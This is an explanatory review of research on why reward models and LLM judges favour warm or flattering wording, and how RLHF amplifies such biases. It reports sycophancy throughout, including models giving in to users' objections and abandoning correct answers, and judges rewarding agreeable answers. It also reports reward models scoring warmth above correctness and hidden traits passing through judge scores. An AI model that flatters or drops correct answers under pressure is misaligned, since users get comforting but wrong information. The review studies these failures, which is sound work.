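Reward models are easier to test than people because they give the same answer the same score every time, and a researcher can run hundreds of thousands of answers through them. To check whether a reward model favors warm wording, the researcher could have it score the plain and warm answers about leftover rice, after adding a neutral sentence to the plain one so that the lengths match. If the warm versions kept scoring higher across many questions, the model would be rewarding warmth itself.

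Few published tests isolate the effect of tone on reward models this well. Some change the answer's content along with its tone, and others test LLM judges instead.

### Every word as an answer

In the broadest test, Christian and colleagues had ten openly available reward models score every token (word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as an answer to what is "the greatest thing ever". The models built on Gemma have about 256,000 tokens and those built on Llama about 128,000, including emoji, scraps of computer code and words in many languages. The method can't test answers much longer than one token, because even the smaller vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

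The models gave their highest scores to quite different words. A small Gemma-based model scored "love" highest and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence. A small Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to broken code.

Christian and colleagues measured the emotion in each word with two lexicons, which are lists of words that experts have rated for emotional meaning. Bing marks words as positive or negative, and AFINN-111 rates them from −5 to 5. With both lexicons, the reward models scored positive words higher than negative ones.

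The researchers then fitted separate lines to the positive and the negative words. The slope of each line is how much the reward score rises per point of sentiment. In eight of the ten models, the slope was steeper for positive words, so the scores differed more between a mildly pleasant word and a wonderful one than between an unpleasant word and a horrific one.

These results don't prove a bias towards positive language, because the question was about "the greatest thing ever". A reward model without that bias should still score "love" above "murder". Christian and colleagues make this point themselves, and when they repeated the search with "the worst thing ever", negative words scored higher. The slope was also steeper for negative words on average, although only five of the ten models showed this individually.

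If the models simply gave a large, fixed bonus to positive words, those words would have done well on both questions. The reversal suggests that most of the original effect came from how well the words fitted the question. A smaller bonus could still be hiding underneath. Suppose each point of sentiment changes the score by a because of how well the word fits the question, and by b because the model favours positive words whatever the question. Then

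slope for "greatest" = b + a

slope for "worst" = b − a

The average of the two slopes is b. For example, made-up slopes of 0.5 and −0.3 would give an a of 0.4 and a b of 0.1. This method assumes that fit matters equally for both questions, but it would give a rough estimate of the bias. Christian and colleagues compared the slopes without separating them into a and b.

They did find a possible hint of such a bonus. When they searched for short phrases that the small Gemma-based model scored highly, the best answer to the "greatest" question scored about 9.4, while the best answer to the "worst" question, a version of "regret", scored only 4.6. They suggest that the model may penalize negative sentiment even when a question calls for it. But reward scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, so this gap is weak evidence.

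Some longer answers are more suggestive. Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts with a string of text and keeps swapping tokens to raise the reward model's score. One high-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?" ended with "Cheers friend!" and another included "congratulations" and "dearly". These words don't help answer the question, so the model may have been scoring friendliness for its own sake. However, the same answers contain a lot of near-nonsense, and the algorithm may have left in words that add little to the score. Deleting "Cheers friend!" and scoring the answer again would show how much the phrase added.

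With the "best thing ever" prompt, all ten models also gave higher scores to more common words. Positive words tend to be more common in English, so Christian and colleagues adjusted for sentiment. The effect of frequency then remained clear in only two models with that prompt, but in eight with the "worst thing ever" prompt. An apparent preference for positive words could therefore partly be a preference for common ones, and vice versa.

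### Love above gravity

A reward model is supposed to reflect what people value, so Christian and colleagues also compared the models' scores with people's choices on EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things from Wikipedia and asks which they "rank higher". About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among roughly 7,500 items, such as "Sliced bread" and "Freedom of the press". The researchers had each reward model score the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever.

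Kendall's tau (τ) measures agreement between two rankings and runs from −1, when one is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. It averaged 0.29 between the models and people, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39, and 0.55 between one model and another. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. A typical model therefore agreed with people on just under two-thirds of pairs and with another model on more than three-quarters.

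The 0.29 covers disagreements of every kind, so it doesn't specifically measure a preference for emotional concepts. The evidence for that preference comes from the top of the rankings. People ranked "Universe" first and "Gravity" seventh, while the models ranked each of them about 320th on average. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first and a sixth chose "Compassion", although another chose "Sports bra".

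A rank of 320th out of 7,500 still puts gravity in the top 5%, so these differences are less dramatic than they sound. The models also did not simply sort the items by how pleasant they sound. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

People and models were also given different questions. The website asked visitors which of two things they "rank higher", which may well have made them think about importance and so favor gravity. The models were asked about "the greatest thing ever", which more readily suggests "love". The visitors also saw pictures, and they were neither a representative sample nor the people whose choices had trained the models.

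Some of the largest gaps between people's rankings and the models' involved sex and identity groups. People ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but its average rank across the models was 6,591st, near the bottom tenth of the list. In the search over single tokens, "homosexuals" was among the lowest-scoring answers from the small Llama-based model. Some of the lowest-scoring phrases in the small Gemma-based model contained the word "Jews", whether the question was about the greatest thing ever or the worst.

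The word's low score on both questions suggests that the model penalises any mention of it. If the model had learned contempt for Jewish people, the word might have scored well as an answer to "the worst thing ever". Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is training for harmlessness. Hateful or unsafe answers often mention minority groups, and annotators reject those answers, so a reward model can learn that the groups' names predict rejection. Penalising "toxin" in advice about food safety is much the same mistake. A negative word may also score badly because of the kinds of answers it appeared in during training instead of the feeling it expresses, which complicates the results from the emotion lexicons.

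### Rewriting an answer twice

A researcher can't separate tone from substance using one-word answers, since replacing "gravity" with "love" changes what the answer claims. Separating them requires longer answers in more than one tone.

Existing positive and negative answers differ in more than tone, so comparing their average scores has the same weakness as comparing raw win rates on Arena. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of negative answers that happen to have more typos.

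Having a language model rewrite each answer in a different tone is better, but the rewriter usually changes other things too. For example, it might correct typos. Reber and colleagues saw signs of such changes when they rewrote HH-RLHF answers to reverse their sentiment and then rewrote them again to restore it, because the scores did not return to their original values.

Their solution is to ignore the original answer and compare the two rewrites. For an answer that was plain to begin with, the estimate is

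effect of warmth = r(warm rewrite) − r(warm rewrite made plain again)

Suppose a reward model scores answers higher for correct spelling but not for warmth. A plain answer with typos scores 2.0, and a warm rewrite that also corrects the spelling scores 2.5. Comparing the rewrite with the original would wrongly attribute the half-point increase to warmth. But when the rewriter makes the warm answer plain again, the spelling stays correct and the score stays at 2.5, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that warmth has no effect.

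Reber and colleagues prove that the method works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. Spelling corrections probably meet the first condition, but changes in length often don't. Making an answer warmer usually adds words and making it plainer removes them, so a reward model's preference for longer answers would still look like a preference for warmth.

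The method also depends on what the researcher asks the rewriter to change. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o makes a film review more positive by changing "the worst movie" to "the best movie". A film review's main substance is its verdict, so this rewrite changes the substance along with the sentiment.

### Testing for a taste for flattery

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used this double rewriting to test four reward models and three LLM judges on five features common in chatbots' answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers, with more of the feature in one answer than in the other, and had three people judge each pair.

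Their best-known result is that reward models tended to choose answers with more of a given feature (an average correlation of +0.36 across the five features), while people were slightly less likely to choose them (−0.12). Over all the pairs, the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges 39% of the time.

This is limited evidence about emotional wording, because sycophancy is the only feature that has much to do with tone. The reward models chose the more agreeable answer about as often as people did, or slightly less often, so the gap between the two averages must come mostly from the other features. For example, the models chose the longer answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people. For jargon, the figures were about 48% and 21%.

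The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the sycophancy pairs, but there seems to have been almost no shared human preference for them to match. People chose the agreeable answer about half the time, and a model that guessed at random would have disagreed with the majority on about half the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 1 when all three people made the same choice and as two-thirds when only two did. After they dropped ties and three-way splits, agreement on the sycophancy pairs averaged 74%. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, because all three would match a quarter of the time.

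Three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with 50% for people. The difference is clear even with only 100 pairs.

But agreeable answers can differ from plain ones in substance as well as tone. The researchers told GPT-4o to make each answer "more agreeable with the user", for instance by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language. The test messages expressed opinions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" An agreeable answer may sound friendlier, but it may also concede that modern art is lazy. The result could reflect a preference for agreement, friendly wording, or both. The instruction also told GPT-4o not to go "over the top", so the pairs provide little evidence about gushing praise.

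All four reward models had learned from the same preference data, Skywork, and different data might have given a different result. In later tests, reward models were still easily swayed by style in general. For example, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five reward models on a style-conflict test built from Arena votes, which doesn't isolate emotional tone. The models identified the preferred answer in only 20–51% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

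### Scholarly answers and gloomy ones

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a study of LLM judges, contains the test that best holds substance fixed. The researchers collected an answer to each of 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They then changed one superficial cue at a time and had the judges score every version from 1 to 10.

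A language model varied the tone by rewriting each answer in a "positive" and a "negative" version. One question was where a man is if he is lying on moss and looking up at trees. The original answer was a forest, because moss and trees are typical of one. In the "positive" version, the man was "situated" on the moss, and moss and trees were "taxonomically associated" with a forest biome. The "negative" version included the question "How could this be any clearer?" and the phrases "wretched, damp moss" and "miserable forest". Both versions kept the original conclusion.

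Xu and colleagues checked that the rewriting had not damaged the answers. Graduate students compared 250 of the tone rewrites with the originals on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. The average scores were 3.02 for factual consistency and 2.97 for overall quality.

These are the average changes in the scores given by one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, whose average for the original answers was 5.84.

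| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the answer was carefully revised, or that nobody had reviewed it | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Scholarly tone, or an exasperated and gloomy one | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Slightly longer, or shorter | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Citation added, or marked as missing | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Attributed to GPT-4, or to GPT-2 | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Author from a well-regarded group, or a disliked one | −0.19 | −0.94 |
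| Most reviewers liked the answer, or disliked it | −0.46 | −1.56 |

Averaged over all cues, unfavourable versions lowered scores much more than favourable ones raised them. All seven judges showed this imbalance, although it was smaller in GPT-4.1, whose scores fell by 0.36 on average. Xu and colleagues compare it to negativity bias, the human tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones.

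But the imbalance doesn't hold for tone. A gloomy tone changed the score by less than a tenth of a point, the smallest effect of any unfavourable cue and smaller than that of the scholarly tone. The judge's scores evidently changed much more in response to a note about other reviewers' opinions than to an answer that called a forest miserable.

Xu and colleagues made the "positive" version by adding "objective, neutral, and scholarly terms", not emotionally positive ones. The result therefore suggests that this judge slightly prefers academic wording to exasperated wording, by about a quarter of a point in total, but it doesn't show whether the judge would reward kindness, enthusiasm or sympathy. The judge is also a small model from 2024, and the breakdown by cue covers no other model.

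The choice of questions may matter too. Saim and Jiang's experiment on moral judgement also included Llama-3.1-8B, and mentioning a positive emotion raised its ratings by 0.92 on a seven-point scale. The two experiments differ in several ways, including whose emotion they varied. The gap may exist because a factual or arithmetic question has a right answer, so the judge can rely on more than tone, while a contested moral question may not have one. If so, tests on benchmark questions will underestimate how much tone matters when someone asks for advice about a divorce.

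Xu and colleagues also plotted the judge's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading an answer, for four of the altered cues, including tone. Most of the altered answers lay far from the original ones, but the distance was only weakly related to the judge's score. A change of tone can therefore be easy to detect inside a model without having much influence on its output. Likewise, finding that a reward model represents warmth internally would not show that it rewards warmth.

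### A reward model trained on "love" reactions

One reward model learned to score emotional wording highly because its training data rewarded that wording. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would give a message a "love" reaction. The training data was a million conversations, a tenth of which contained a love reaction. The researchers read the loved messages and found that they typically had a positive or encouraging tone, ended the conversation on a pleasant note, or gave factual answers that seemed correct.

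The reward model learned the first two patterns much better than the third. It gave high scores to emotional, empathetic messages, many of them farewells. One of these included "Keep shining your light!" and ended by telling the user they were loved. The model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

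This is a clear example of a reward model that scores warmth while largely missing correctness, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward models do the same. A love reaction signals affection, so a model that predicts it is supposed to favour messages people feel affectionate about. The reactions also depend on earlier parts of the conversation. A user who has just said thank you is probably already pleased, and may react to the chatbot's goodbye because of its earlier help. Ordinary preference data partly avoids this problem because it compares two answers to the same message from the same user.

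## Does the bias come from the preference labels or from earlier training?

The reward model trained on "love" reactions learned its preference for warmth from its labels. Other reward models may get a similar preference from the language model they started as, which has already gone through pretraining (learning to predict text) and usually supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers). A bias from either stage could remain even if the annotators judged only substance.

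### Love or freedom

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues looked for inherited values in ten reward models whose vocabularies they had searched earlier. Four were built on Gemma and six on Llama. They had each model score words as answers to 54 questions. Half asked about the greatest thing ever, in varying words, and half about the worst.

The words came from two lists that psychologists had compiled. One contains words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with other people ("love", "family", "friendship"). The other covers five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

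On the "greatest" questions, the Gemma-based models scored communion words moderately higher, and agency words moderately lower, than the Llama-based models did (d = 0.40 to 0.43). Both families scored communion words highly. The Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

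When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words lower than the Llama-based models did. As with positive words in the earlier search, this suggests that the models differ in what they treat as good, rather than in how much they favor warm wording.

The results for the moral foundations were less consistent. On the "greatest" questions, the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, and the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. On the "worst" questions, the difference for care reversed, but the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not, so those three may reflect a preference for the words themselves.

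### Tracing the difference to the language models

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so Christian and colleagues could check whether the underlying models already differed in the same way. On 82 nouns about agency or communion, Gemma 2 2B ranked the communion nouns higher as answers to the "greatest" questions, while Llama 3.2 3B ranked the agency nouns higher. The rankings reversed for the "worst" questions. This pattern appeared both in the versions trained as assistants and in those that had only been pretrained, so the difference existed before either model was trained on preference labels.

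The researchers also searched the whole shared vocabulary, without choosing words in advance. Training a model on a reward raises the probability of high-reward answers, so the change in probability between any two models can be treated as a reward that would turn one into the other. For a word with probability p in Gemma and q in Llama, that reward is essentially log q − log p. Used alone, this formula gives extreme scores to junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the word's average probability:

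score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

If Llama gives a word a 40% chance and Gemma gives it 10%, the score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. A code fragment with a chance of one in a billion in Llama and one in a trillion in Gemma scores almost zero, even though the ratio between its probabilities is 1,000 rather than 4.

Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score (0.50) and "Love" the second lowest (−0.39), just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

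### How much preference data narrows the gap

Existing reward models differ in more than their starting point, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the same settings and preference data for both, and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps.

Training on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset narrowed the gap between the two models over the first four saved copies, after which it stopped closing. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

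The team repeated the comparison with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, and roughly 100,000 pairs offset most of it. That number may not apply to other models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based model at the largest amount of data. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that team's method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

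Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, using a measure closer to tone. They used a psychological model of polite speech in which a speaker weighs competing goals. The choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects on how language models weighed these goals than the choice of preference dataset or training algorithm did.

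Comparing base models can reveal only how they differ. If Gemma, Llama and Qwen all learned the same bias toward warm wording from internet text, their reward models would share it and these experiments would not detect it. Reward models do share some leanings. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven of them with public opinion surveys. Some models matched people's opinions more closely than others, but the ranking of which social groups each model matched best was fairly similar across models (an average correlation of 0.67). The seven models differed in both base model and preference data, so the similarity could come from either.

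### The stage in between

Supervised fine-tuning may matter more than pretraining or preference data for some behaviour that people call sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three open models after each stage of training, using average scores on the ELEPHANT measures of validation, indirectness and accepting the user's framing.

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
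|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

On average, fine-tuning added 31 points and preference training added 0.3. The 31-point figure is less certain, because the pretrained models needed a different prompt format and the researchers scored only their coherent replies. Across the team's three benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

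Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found much the same for opinions. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contentious topics at intervals during training. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, made its answers about immigration 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral. Fine-tuning it on the Alpaca dataset instead barely changed how often it was neutral but made support 15 points more likely. Preference training on two standard datasets then usually changed little, although one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points.

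In the standard preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or writing style. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs that took opposite stances, direct preference optimisation did shift the models' opinions. Preference data may therefore not change a model's opinions because it contains little information about them, but still teach the model which tone to use.

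A bias from fine-tuning may still stem from people's choices. The answers in WildChat came from OpenAI's chatbots, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences. If those earlier annotators favoured warmth, a new model could pick up the same preference by imitating the answers. *DailyDilemmas* (2024) reports that the assistant version of Llama 3 70B gave more weight to values linked with positive emotion than the pretrained version did, which is a hint that training after the pretraining stage can favour pleasant feelings. But that comparison covers one model and doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of preference training.

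### Sycophancy from pairs that barely show it

The usual account of how preference data causes sycophancy is that the chosen answers agree with users more often than the rejected ones do. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) develop this account and acknowledge that earlier evidence doesn't cleanly separate the possible causes. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (August 2026) describe a case that doesn't fit this account.

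Researchers asked OLMo 3 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time before preference training and 31.6% of the time afterwards.

The preference data contained little agreement with users for a model to copy. An AI judge found that 5.93% of the chosen answers agreed with a view the user had expressed, compared with 6.41% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in to the user.

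The explanation seems to lie in which models wrote the answers. For nearly half the pairs, nobody had compared the answers at all. OLMo's developers had labelled everything from a large Qwen model as chosen and everything from a tiny one as rejected, on the theory that a model can learn from the difference in quality. The reward that best fits such labels is

r(answer) = log P(large model writes it) − log P(tiny model writes it)

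A student trained on these pairs moves towards whatever distinguishes the large model from the tiny one, which can include habits that the dataset's prompts never bring out. The large Qwen model gave in to objections 13.6% of the time and the tiny one 0.6%.

Blank and colleagues tested this by having different pairs of models write new answers to the same prompts and retraining the student each time. Some of the results are below. The student's rate before this training was 12.5%.

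| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | How often each writer gave in | How often the student gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6% / 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6% / 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7% / 5.3% | 6.6% |

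Across 15 such pairs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The OLMo 2 rows suggest that this isn't just an effect of size, because the smaller OLMo 2 model was more sycophantic and choosing its answers raised the student's rate. In the last two Qwen rows, the 14B model gave in slightly less often than the 4B model, but choosing its answers nearly doubled the student's rate. Something else about larger Qwen models must also have contributed.

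This makes the problem hard to fix by deleting suspicious examples. Blank and colleagues used the student's internal activity to find the 60,000 pairs most closely associated with the behaviour, but removing them did not reduce it. A random sample of 75,000 pairs produced almost the full effect. Similarly, if a warm-sounding model supplied most of the chosen answers in a dataset, deleting the gushing ones might leave many small wording differences that still favoured warmth.

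But nobody has shown this for warmth. The judge was instructed not to count politeness, praise or a warm tone as agreement, so the chosen answers might have been visibly warmer without affecting the 5.93%. If so, a filter for tone could detect a difference that a filter for agreement missed.

An LLM judge's scores can also pass a trait to the model being trained. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, small student models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge that favoured a particular animal scored them. The student's preference shifted detectably towards that animal in 17 of 48 set-ups, though usually too little to change its answers. Judges that favoured rude or harsh answers could also pass on those preferences. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

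Such hidden signals may be detectable in a whole dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method that recovered descriptions of a hidden trait, such as sycophancy, from preference pairs that looked unrelated to it. But the researchers had selected those pairs to transmit the trait, which should make it easier to detect.

### Why two studies of the same model disagree

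Yang and colleagues also tested how often OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers in response to objections. Preference training raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%, but the objections included arguments and citations, which may have left less room for an increase. When Blank and colleagues used objections that named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave in about 97% of the time both before and after preference training.

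Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, that a model switches to a suggested answer only if the suggestion's influence is at least as large as the lead its own answer had over the suggested one. A model that becomes more confident during training may therefore switch less often even if it gives the user's opinion just as much weight.

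One study of 13 versions of open models separated deference to a claim in the question from dropping an answer because the user objected to it. The deference was already present after pretraining, and every pretrained model gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping an answer after an objection was largely absent at that stage and appeared in every model with further training.

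### How much each source can explain

How much of the bias comes from preference labels and how much from earlier training depends on the behaviour. In their earlier study, Christian and colleagues found that the choice between Gemma and Llama accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently reward models ranked words. The rest includes the effects of preference data, training method and model size. The 27% covers the whole vocabulary, so the share for affectionate words could be higher or lower.

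In the three models that Yang and colleagues tested, supervised fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the increase in validation and indirectness after pretraining. Preference training added 19 of OLMo 3's 31.6 points (about 60%) for giving in to a simple objection. In Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came from a wider mix of models, preference training lowered the rate of giving in from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu's answers with ones from the large and tiny Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%.

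No one has measured how much each source contributes to a bias toward warm wording specifically. A researcher could train reward models from several base models on pairs in which warmth had no bearing on the choice, then score warm and plain versions of the same answers. If the reward models still scored the warm versions higher, the bias would probably come from the base model. Adding pairs with ordinary labels would then show how much the annotators' choices contributed.

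## How does a small preference for tone grow during training?

Wherever a reward model's bonus for warmth comes from, its effect on the chatbot depends on how strongly training then favours high scores. A simple formula for the reward is enough to show how a slight preference can grow:

r = a·s + b·v

Substance, *s*, is 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Warmth, *v*, is 1 if the answer is warm and 0 if it is plain. The reward model gives *a* points for being right and *b* points for being warm, so the total reward is *as* + *bv*. Real reward models respond to many more features and combine them in less simple ways, but this formula separates the effect of tone from the effect of substance.

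Suppose warm answers win 55% of comparisons with plain answers of equal substance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training a reward model is a logistic regression on differences in reward. The reward bonus for warmth, b, is therefore the log-odds of the 55% win rate, or ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20.

### Two ways to arrive at the same bonus

The obvious explanation for the 55% is that annotators like warmth. But a reward model can learn the same bonus from annotators who don't care about tone at all. Suppose they choose a right answer over a wrong one 70% of the time, as in the rice example, and otherwise pick at random. Suppose also that the warm answers in the dataset are right 75% of the time and the plain ones only 50%. Random pairs of one warm and one plain answer then look like this:

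| Which answer is right | Share of pairs | Warm answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the warm one | 37.5% | 70% |
| Only the plain one | 12.5% | 30% |
| Both or neither | 50% | 50% |

Overall, the warm answer wins 55% of the time. A reward model that can't check the facts will therefore give warmth the same 0.20 points as before. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias: when a model leaves out something that matters, it gives the credit to whatever tends to accompany it. A rough rule for its size is

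learned b ≈ true b + a × (how much more often warm answers are right)

With a = 0.85, this gives 0 + 0.85 × 0.25, or about 0.21. The rule is slightly off because the logistic function is curved.

A reward model that judged correctness perfectly would learn no bonus for warmth from these choices, but actual reward models judge it imperfectly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of maths, where a reward model struggles to learn whether an answer is correct and relies on how detailed the solution is. If many of the better answers in a dataset have a polite tone, the model may likewise reward politeness even where it is irrelevant.

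Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve the problem. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed the problem mathematically for a simplified kind of policy. Their result, as Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) explain in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, is that training makes a model favour every feature that correlates with true value in the training data, even if no label is wrong and the data is unlimited.

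Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) tested this with emojis in *Selective Tie Learning*. They inserted emojis into training pairs so that the safer answer usually had more, then trained a small Llama model on the pairs. The labels always favored the safer answer, and none rewarded emojis for their own sake. They then tested the model on pairs in which the safer answer usually had fewer emojis. It preferred the safer answer only 59.3% of the time, even when the training data included 500 randomly chosen corrective pairs, each containing the same answer with and without emojis.

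A reward bonus for warmth does little harm on the original dataset, where warm answers are better on average. It becomes a problem when the policy generates new answers, because the policy can add warmth without becoming more accurate.

### From 55% to 76%

For a policy that training has fully optimised, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula:

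π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r/β)

Here π is the trained policy's probability of writing an answer, π_ref is the starting policy's probability, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the trained policy move further from the starting policy.

If warm and plain answers are equally accurate, training multiplies the odds of a warm answer by exp(b/β). With b = 0.20 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 7.4. If 30% of a policy's answers were warm before training, the odds were 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Training raises them to about 3.2, which makes 76% of its answers warm.

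| β | Odds of a warm answer multiplied by | Share of warm answers, from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% |

Annotators preferred warm answers by 55 to 45, or odds of 1.22 to 1. Training with a KL penalty weight of β = 1 multiplies the policy's odds of a warm answer by 1.22 once, but lowering β to 0.1 repeats that multiplication ten times, which raises the odds by a factor of about 7.

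The effect of these β values depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

Training also magnifies the preference for correct answers. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.85 points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nearly 4,800, so a preference for warmth needn't make the policy less accurate. The danger is in questions where annotators can barely tell right from wrong. In the earlier example of careless fact-checking, the warm but wrong answer about rice scored 0.20 points higher than the plain, correct one and won only about 55% of their comparisons. Training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the dangerous answer, relative to the correct one, by nearly eight.

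### When answers differ more in substance than in tone

If warmth and substance vary independently, the formula gives the same increase in warmth however much the answers differ in substance. But it also assumes that the policy can keep improving its substance for as long as the reward model rewards it. Real training stops before that point, and a developer may limit how far the policy moves in total.

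The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of that distance and the one the penalty uses. Suppose the part of the score that comes from substance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, half the size of the warmth bonus. Training at β = 0.1 then makes 76% of answers warm, as before. If the standard deviation were 1 point, the developer would need a β of about 0.73 to keep the total KL divergence the same. Most of the movement would then go towards better substance, and only 36% of answers would be warm.

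The same dilution appears in best-of-n sampling, which uses a reward model without changing the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If all the answers are equal in substance, the winner is warm unless every answer is plain, which happens with probability 0.7^n. The winner is therefore warm 76% of the time with four answers and almost always with 16. If substance adds variation of 0.1 points to the scores, the best of 16 is warm about 93% of the time, but this falls to about 38% with variation of 1 point.

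Tone therefore matters most when the reward model scores the answers about equally on substance. This can happen when the question is so easy that every answer is right, when it is so hard that every answer is wrong, or when the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### The conditions for amplification

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves more general results that don't depend on a two-part reward. The paper is about agreement with a user's false belief, but its mathematics applies to any property an answer either has or lacks, including warmth.

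In the central theorem, each answer that the starting policy might write to a given prompt has a weight of exp(r/β). Training makes agreement more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average weight than the others. If the starting policy always or never agrees, training doesn't change how often it agrees, because all its possible answers are of the same kind.

When the penalty is strong, training favors whichever group of answers has the higher average reward. With a weaker penalty, the highest-scoring answers have more influence and can reverse this result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of the corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. The agreeing answers have the higher average score, and training at β = 1 makes agreement more common. At β = 0.5, the few high-scoring corrections have enough influence to make agreement less common. A similar theorem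 covers best-of-n, where a larger n also gives the highest-scoring answers more influence.

The paper then traces the reward gap back to the annotators. It considers pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and averages the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing one. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will score agreement higher on average exactly when this average is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the model will still do so if the average is positive and large enough to outweigh the error.

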